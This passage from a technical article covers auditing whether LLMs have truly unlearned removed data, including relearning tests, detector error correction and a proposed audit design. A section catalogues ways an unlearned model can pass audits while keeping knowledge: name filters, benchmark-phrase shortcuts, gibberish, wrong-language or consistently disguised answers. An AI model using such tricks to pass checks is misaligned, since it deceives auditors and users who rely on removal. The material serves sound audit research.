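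When the new data does include the removed facts, any model will learn some of them, so the auditor has to compare speeds. Dorna and colleagues retrained unlearned models and a retain-only model on the forget set itself and calculated

relearning ratio = (retain-only model's gain) ÷ (unlearned model's gain)

with values above 1 counted as 1. A model that has really lost the facts should learn them no faster than one that never had them, which gives a ratio of 1. The average was 0.48 for gains in ROUGE and 0.43 for changes in the Truth Ratio, so the unlearned models typically recovered about twice as fast. All of them had counted as unlearned by the score in question before the retraining. The Truth Ratio is very good at telling whether a model ever learned the facts, but a model that passes it may still be close to knowing them again.

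Studies of models' internal activity, including the one by Lee, Kim and Jo, also find knowledge that unlearned models no longer express.

### What an outside auditor can run

| Check | Access to the model | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the reference answer | Token probabilities for text the auditor supplies | A retain-only model, to know what score to expect |
| Truth Ratio | The same | Paraphrases, wrong answers and, for TOFU's test, a retain-only model |
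| Membership inference | The same | The original texts, and either matched unseen texts or a retain-only model |
| Relearning | The weights, or a service that fine-tunes the model | Data without the answers, or a retain-only model that gets the same training |

An outsider can run all four checks on an open-weight model, but the first three are hard to interpret because the outsider has no retain-only model for comparison. Relearning on data without the answers is least affected by this, because a large recovery is informative even without a baseline. It also most closely resembles what a determined user of the model could do.

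Closed models are harder to audit because many commercial services return only text, or give probabilities only for tokens the model itself writes, which rules out the first three checks. Some services let customers fine-tune a model, and Hu and colleagues point out that this is enough for relearning. The provider might block training data on a sensitive subject, but Yoon and colleagues note that harmless data in the right sentence form would be hard to filter out.

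An auditor who can only chat with the model can still approximate the Truth Ratio for short answers. The auditor asks for the time of the breakup a few hundred times, with random sampling switched on, and counts how often the model says 73 seconds, in any wording, and how often it gives each wrong time. If 73 comes up far more often than any other number, the model still favours the correct time, even if most of its answers are wrong. If the model always refuses, there are no answers to count, and only the developer or someone else with the weights can investigate further.

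## Turning detections into a verdict that is hard to game

An audit produces a count of flagged replies. To infer from that count what knowledge the model retains, the auditor has to allow for the detector's mistakes and for anything the developer did, on purpose or not, that lowered the count without removing the knowledge.

### From flagged replies to leaks

Flagged replies are a mixture of real leaks and false alarms:

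observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

The observed rate is the share of replies that the detector flags, and the true rate is the share that leak. Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They show that the uncorrected rate overestimates low true rates and underestimates high ones. For a judge with 60 percent sensitivity and 98 percent specificity, the error changes direction at a true rate of about 5 percent. The uncorrected rate is 2 percent if the model leaks nothing and 31 percent if half its replies leak.

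Suppose a detector catches only 10 percent of leaks, as a word-overlap score might when a model paraphrases heavily, and never raises a false alarm. If it flags 2 percent of replies, the true leak rate is 0.02 ÷ 0.10, or 20 percent. This result depends heavily on the detector's specificity, the share of leak-free replies it leaves unflagged. If the specificity is 99 percent instead of 100, the same 2 percent implies a true rate of 11 percent, and if it is 98 percent, every flag could be a false alarm.

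A count of zero also needs correcting. If none of 400 independent replies is flagged, the flagging rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ 400, or 0.75 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, 400 replies would produce no flags about 5 percent of the time. If the detector catches 60 percent of leaks, a flagging rate of 0.75 percent corresponds to a leak rate of 0.75 ÷ 0.60, or 1.25 percent. With the detector that catches 10 percent, the upper limit on the leak rate would be 7.5 percent.

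Questions about the same person are not independent, because a model that kept some details about them probably kept others. If the 400 questions concern 20 people drawn from a much larger group, the auditor should count people, not questions. Even with a perfect detector, finding no leaks about those 20 people rules out only the possibility that the model leaks details about more than about 14 percent of the larger group.

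False alarms become a bigger problem when one flagged reply is enough to mark a fact as remembered. If a judge with 98 percent specificity makes independent errors, it passes all of 30 harmless replies about a forgotten fact with probability 0.98³⁰, or about 55 percent, so it wrongly marks about 45 percent of forgotten facts as remembered. If it instead gives the same verdict on every reply about a given fact, the figure is 2 percent. A real judge probably falls somewhere in between.

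If errors are independent, a judge needs a specificity of 99.83 percent to keep the chance of any false alarm in 30 harmless replies below 5 percent. Confirming this would take about 1,750 harmless replies without a false alarm. Having people check the flags is easier. With 100 forgotten facts and 30 replies each, a judge with 98 percent specificity would raise about 60 false alarms, which one person could read in an hour or two.

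### How certain the corrected rate is

Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates, from a sample that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and their co-authors give the variance of the corrected rate as

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate among n replies, and θ is the corrected rate. The specificity q₀ comes from m₀ labelled harmless replies, and the sensitivity q₁ from m₁ labelled leaks.

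Suppose a judge flags 50 of 1,000 replies. On 100 labelled leaks and 100 labelled harmless replies, its sensitivity was 80 percent and its specificity 98 percent. The corrected leak rate is (0.05 − 0.02) ÷ (0.80 − 0.02), or 3.8 percent, with a 95 percent margin of 3.8 points either way, so the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to twice the estimate. Most of this uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate. With 1,000 labelled harmless replies, the margin would shrink to 2.1 points. When leaks are rare, an auditor should therefore label many more harmless replies than leaks. The rule that Lee, Zeng and their co-authors derive gives about six harmless replies per leak in this example.

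*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction on a large scale. GPT-5.4 judged whether the items in each of 65,704 pairs, drawn from different reviewers, were similar. On a labelled sample, it had recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. To get an interval, the researchers recalculated the result 10,000 times, varying both the data and the two error rates. They note that the method assumes the same error rates for all pairs.

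That assumption can fail badly when an auditor reuses one model's error rates for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used Mistral Large to grade biology answers from two models. The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. The second figure is so close to zero that the judge may have been guessing. In one subject, using shared error rates gave a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

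Unlearned models often produce hedged, garbled or foreign-language replies that the original model would not. The detector's error rates, if measured on the original model's fluent answers, may therefore be wrong for the unlearned model, so the auditor should label a sample of the unlearned model's replies.

### Detectors in series

To save money, an auditor may run replies through a cheap filter and pass only the flagged ones to a better judge. A leak then counts only if both stages catch it. If the filter catches 90 percent of leaks and the judge catches 95 percent of those it receives, together they catch 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86 percent.

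If the 95 percent comes from a test on all kinds of leaks, this calculation assumes that the two stages miss leaks independently. Without that assumption, the combined figure could be anywhere from 85 percent, if they never miss the same leak, to 90 percent, if the filter misses every leak that the judge would miss. It can't be higher than the sensitivity of the weaker stage, so a word-overlap filter that catches 10 percent of reworded leaks limits the audit to catching 10 percent of them, however good the judge is.

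The table also includes false alarms, assuming that the filter wrongly flags 20 percent of harmless replies, the judge wrongly flags 2 percent, and their errors are independent.

| | Leaks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 90% | 20% |
| Judge alone | 95% | 2% |
| Both must flag the reply | 85.5% | 0.4% |
| Either can flag the reply | 99.5% | 21.6% |

Requiring two flags suits an auditor who has few people to check the results. If the auditor must avoid misses and has people to read the false alarms, accepting either flag is a better fit.

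### Lower scores without removal

A developer who trains a model on the audit's own measure can lower the score while much of the knowledge remains. In the reward experiments by Balbastre and colleagues, RWKU's word-overlap score and a separate LLM judge gave different results for how well the same models had unlearned. The table gives medians over ten famous people for the 3-billion-parameter model. The judge's verdicts cover 60 questions per person that the researchers had kept out of training.

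| Training rewarded | Change in RWKU forget score | Held-out replies that leaked content | Held-out replies that refused or avoided the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding forbidden words | −0.316 | 32.5% | 73.3% |
| Avoiding forbidden words without refusing | −0.217 | 45.0% | 32.5% |
| Refusing | −0.261 | 0% | 100% |

A fourth reward came from an LLM judge that favoured useful answers on the broader topic. It also lowered the RWKU score, and only 1.7 percent of replies leaked. Almost every reply had leaked before training, so all four rewards reduced leakage. But the model with the table's largest fall in RWKU score still leaked in about a third of its replies. An auditor who saw only the RWKU scores would have ranked it above the model that leaked nothing.

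The refusal reward had a loophole too. When asked about Marlon Brando's acting technique, a 7-billion-parameter model replied only "This method is transformative," and the refusal detector classified this as a refusal.

Publishing the questions makes an audit even easier to game. In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) added a filter to TOFU that replaced the output with a refusal whenever the question or answer contained the full name of an author to be forgotten. The filter blocked between 99.7 and 100 percent of the forget questions and none of the others, although the model had not changed. They also examined a published method that uses a classifier to recognise WMDP questions. The classifier had learned to rely on an introductory phrase that the test software adds to name each question's subject. Without the phrase, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37 percent, worse than guessing.

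Such shortcuts often fail when one prompt combines removed and retained material. Thaker and colleagues asked about a forgotten author and a retained one in the same prompt. A retrained model got the first wrong and the second right. The classifier-based method revealed both answers, and a model trained to refuse answered neither question. These methods date from 2024, but combined questions are easy to write and look like ordinary use.

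A model can also pass because it is broken. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, ran membership inference on small models that were supposed to have unlearned some records. They tried one method at seven strengths on scientific abstracts. Four strengths made the deleted records indistinguishable from unseen ones, as perfect removal would, but also ruined the models. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose between 13-fold and 49-million-fold on the records the models were supposed to keep.

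Replies in the wrong language are easier to catch. Hwang and colleagues identify the language of every run of three to six words in a reply. Their score is the percentage of runs that don't match the question's language. After English-only unlearning, Qwen2 scored 100 on English, German and Russian questions and 95.7 on Korean ones. Llama 2 scored below 1 in all five languages tested.

Wrong answers can also hide knowledge. *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface* (Duong, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studied software that removes personal details from medical texts. The researchers replaced words that revealed a patient's sex with words for the opposite sex instead of deleting them. This version got the best result on a common kind of privacy score, because a language model guessed wrong for 74 percent of patients. When the researchers told the model about the swap, the average probability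 it gave the correct sex rose from 0.25 to 0.77.

Similarly, a model that always reversed the digits of removed numbers would answer that Challenger broke apart after 37 seconds. A judge would correctly pass that answer, but anyone who knew the rule could recover the 73. The auditor can check for this by comparing the unlearned model's wrong answers with those of a retain-only model. If the unlearned model gives the same wrong number nearly every time and the retain-only model's guesses vary, the unlearned model may still encode the fact.

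### Facts that no question covers

A model can also keep facts that the audit doesn't test. In *From Chaos to Clarity*, Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the forget set MUSE's questions cover. They used software to turn the text into simple facts, each linking two things, such as "Harry Potter attends Hogwarts". They counted a fact as covered if a MUSE question and its answer mentioned both things.

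| | News articles | Harry Potter books |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in the forget set | 24,763 | 41,123 |
| Covered by MUSE | 193 (0.78%) | 2,922 (7.11%) |
| Facts left after removing those also in the retain set | 16,912 | 27,254 |
| Covered by MUSE | 102 (0.60%) | 473 (1.74%) |

The measure can overstate coverage, since a question can mention two things without asking how they are related. A separate problem, shown in the lower half of the table, is that 84 percent of the 2,922 covered facts from the books were also in the retain set. An audit that counts answers that state these facts as leaks penalises a model for keeping what the developer wanted it to keep.

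The researchers then had a language model write about four questions for each remaining fact, for a total of 69,609 questions on the news articles and 111,855 on the books. They report finding over a thousand times as many cases of surviving knowledge as MUSE. Much of that increase comes from asking hundreds of times as many questions, so the change after unlearning is more informative than the total. With one unlearning method on the news articles, the number of MUSE answers that an entailment model counted as remembered fell from 19 to 3. On the new questions, the number fell from 23,605 to 21,650, or only 8 percent.

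This suggests that MUSE can make unlearning look far more complete than it is, but not all of the 21,650 cases are leaks. When people checked a sample, only 76 percent of the extracted news facts and 61 percent of the book facts were accurate. Jiang and colleagues also give no result for a retain-only model on these questions, so lucky guesses and false alarms could account for many of the cases before and after unlearning.

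Including facts from the retain set raised the average ROUGE score on the news articles by 20 to 26 percent and the entailment score by 32 to 35 percent, depending on the unlearning method. The researchers removed only exact matches between extracted facts, so a fact worded differently in the forget and retain sets could remain in the audit.

An audit with low coverage can still give a good estimate of the overall leak rate, just as an opinion poll can represent a population after questioning a tiny share of it. A sample of 400 facts can be enough, but it must be drawn at random, and the developer must not know which facts are in it. Random sampling is a poor way to find one crucial fact, so if a single step makes a hazardous procedure work, the auditor should test that step directly.

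### A combined design

An audit that deals with these problems could work as follows:

1. The auditor lists the facts in the forget set, removes those that the retain set also states, and draws a secret random sample. Any fact whose leak would be serious on its own goes in as well.
2. Before unlearning, the developer trains the model on some invented facts from the auditor. Half of them then go into the forget set, and the other half stay in the model.
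3. The auditor writes new questions in several phrasings, languages and scripts, including indirect questions and some that combine removed and retained facts.
4. The original model, the unlearned model and a retain-only model all answer the same questions, with the same sampling settings.
5. A cheap filter flags obvious leaks and sets aside empty or duplicate replies. A judge from a different model family than any the developer used grades the rest fact by fact.
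6. People read the flagged replies and a random sample of the unflagged ones, including those the filter set aside, without seeing the judge's verdicts.
7. The auditor reports leaks, refusals, garbled replies, wrong-language replies and performance on retained material separately, and applies a pass rule fixed in advance.

The invented facts that stay in the model are positive controls, so the audit should detect them. If it detects 60 percent of them, its sensitivity is about 60 percent for facts of that kind. This tests the questions, the detector and the final rule together.

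Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) show in *Catching One in Five* why the whole process needs testing. They studied an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Its automatic check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, although human readers confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the system's LLM judge recorded suspected bugs in 125. But the check failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule, so none of the judge's notes affected the result. Measuring only the judge's sensitivity would not have revealed this.

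Sensitivity measured on positive controls could be too high. A model may state a control's invented fact fluently because nobody tried to remove it, while knowledge that survives unlearning may come out in fragments or hedged sentences. This possible overestimate is one reason for people to read unflagged replies as well.

The audit's languages should stay secret for the same reason as its questions. In tests by Lizzo and Heck, a model that had unlearned in Hindi passed in Hindi but not consistently in other languages. A developer who knew which languages the audit used could unlearn only in those.

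The retain-only model, which is retrained without the deleted records, has to pass the audit before the auditor uses it on other models. Gulati and Wunder applied this rule to their membership test, accepting it only if it scored between 0.45 and 0.55, close to chance, on retrained models. On scientific abstracts, it scored 0.47 for both models. On books, it scored 0.12 and 0.26, so it would have failed models that had never trained on the deleted records. The comparison books came from a different group than the deleted ones. When they used comparison books from the same group for one of the models, its score rose from 0.26 to 0.52.

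They also required each trained model to meet every condition at once. The deleted records had to look unseen, the model's predictions had to change mainly on those records, and perplexity on other text could rise by no more than 10 percent. On the abstracts, all three retrained models passed, but no setting of the three unlearning methods did. Averaging over training runs would have hidden some of these failures. For one setting, the three-run average met two of the conditions, but only one run met both, and none met the third. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about larger ones.

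### The design on invented numbers

Suppose the auditor samples 400 facts and collects 30 replies about each, or 12,000 in all. The detectors flag 300 replies, and people confirm 240 of them as leaks. If the auditor stopped there, they would report a leak rate of 2 percent.

People also read 600 of the 11,700 unflagged replies, chosen at random, and find 6 leaks. That 1 percent rate implies about 117 missed leaks in total. The estimated leak rate is (240 + 117) ÷ 12,000, or 3.0 percent, and the detectors caught about 67 percent of the leaks. If the replies are independent, the 95 percent interval for the leak rate runs from about 2.4 to 4.1 percent. This estimate doesn't need the correction formula, because people have checked both groups. If they had found no leaks among the 600, up to about 58 missed leaks would still have been plausible.

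Now suppose 1 percent of the retain-only model's replies give the right answer by luck, so the unlearned model's excess is about 2 percentage points. If the pass rule allows an excess of up to 2 points, the right verdict is "undecided", because the interval includes values on both sides of the limit. The auditor can collect more replies or have people read more of them, but should not change the limit after seeing the result.

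The auditor also has to report results by fact. The estimated 357 leaks could come from 12 facts that leak nearly every time, or from 357 facts that leak once each. The leak rate per reply is 3 percent in both cases, but the share of facts that leaked is 3 percent in the first and 89 percent in the second.

The table shows which parts of the design would expose the tricks described earlier.

| How the model passes without removal | What exposes it |
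|---|---|
| It fails only on published phrasings | Secret phrasings |
| A filter blocks certain names | Indirect questions that avoid the names, and tests on the model without the filter |
| It replies in another language | A multilingual judge and a language check |
| It writes gibberish | Separate scores for retained material |
| It gives a disguised or consistently wrong answer | Comparison with the retain-only model's wrong answers |
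| It keeps facts that earlier audits never asked about | A secret random sample of facts |
| It refuses every question | Relearning tests, which need access to the model's weights or a fine-tuning service |

The last row is the design's main limit, since no detector of leaked text can help there.

### Costs

The judge is probably the cheapest part of the audit. Three models with 12,000 replies each need 36,000 verdicts, which would cost $36 at an assumed price of a tenth of a cent per verdict. Judging 30 replies to each of the 111,855 questions about the Harry Potter books would cost about $3,400 per model. Saving part of that sum does not justify a filter that misses 10 percent of leaks, so the filter in this design only flags obvious leaks and sets aside replies with nothing new to grade.

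Checks on the model's probabilities take little computing time. Gulati and Wunder measured 0.033 seconds per text for a small model on one graphics card. At that speed, scoring one text for each of the 69,609 news questions would take about 40 minutes. Training retain-only models takes far more computing time, so Gulati and Wunder suggest retraining only a limited number to validate the audit, rather than one for every deletion request.

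People's time is likely to be the largest cost after any retraining. Reading 900 replies at one minute each takes 15 hours, or 30 with two readers, and technical material needs specialists. If new expert questions cost about $50 each, roughly what the WMDP questions cost, 400 of them would come to $20,000.

Without the detectors, people could read 900 of the 12,000 replies at random. They would find about 27 leaks, and the interval would run from about 2.1 to 4.3 percent, only a little wider than with the detectors. Similarly, Lee, Zeng and their co-authors found that on one benchmark that compares chatbots, none of the seven judges they tested gave a more precise estimate than using the same number of human labels to grade answers directly. The detectors' main benefit in an audit is that they find 240 specific leaks instead of 27, which shows the developer much more about what the model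 has kept.

### Objections

Whether it is worth removing public knowledge from a model depends on why the developer removed it. A person who wants private details deleted, or a publisher who wants a book removed, objects to this particular model containing the material, even if it is also on the web. For hazardous knowledge, what matters is how much the model helps someone who could also use a search engine. A leak rate doesn't measure that, so the auditor would need a separate trial with people. The auditor should at least turn off the model's web search, or the audit will measure what the model can look up.

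Public facts also tend to appear in many texts. In Jiang and colleagues' work, about a third of the facts in each forget set were also in the retain set. If the developer wants those facts gone, it has to remove them from the retain set too. Otherwise, they don't belong in the audit.

Inference from retained facts is harder to handle. A model that keeps the times of Challenger's liftoff and breakup can still work out that 73 seconds passed between them. Matching facts between the forget and retain sets does not catch this, because neither time is the removed fact. A retain-only model would make the same inference, so the auditor can compare the two models to see whether the unlearning method is at fault. If both give the answer equally often, the method worked, but the forget set was too small for the developer's purpose. The auditor should report this as a separate result, because users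 can still get the removed fact from the model.

Developers may object that they can't check or contest an audit based on secret questions. The auditor can publish a digital fingerprint of the question list before the audit and the list itself afterwards, which proves that nobody changed the questions in between. The next audit then needs new questions. It would need them even if the auditor never published the list, because a developer who hosts the model can record every question sent to it.

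*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that even retraining from scratch can't show an outside observer that a developer has removed the data. It proposes building evidence of deletion into the unlearning process. A pass on a behavioural test should be reported only as showing that, on a secret sample of questions and within a stated margin, the model revealed no more of the material than a model that never had it. It can't prove what happened during training. For commercial models without a retain-only version, auditors can't support even that limited claim about real facts. The invented facts partly make up for this, because the auditor knows that no model could have learned them anywhere else.
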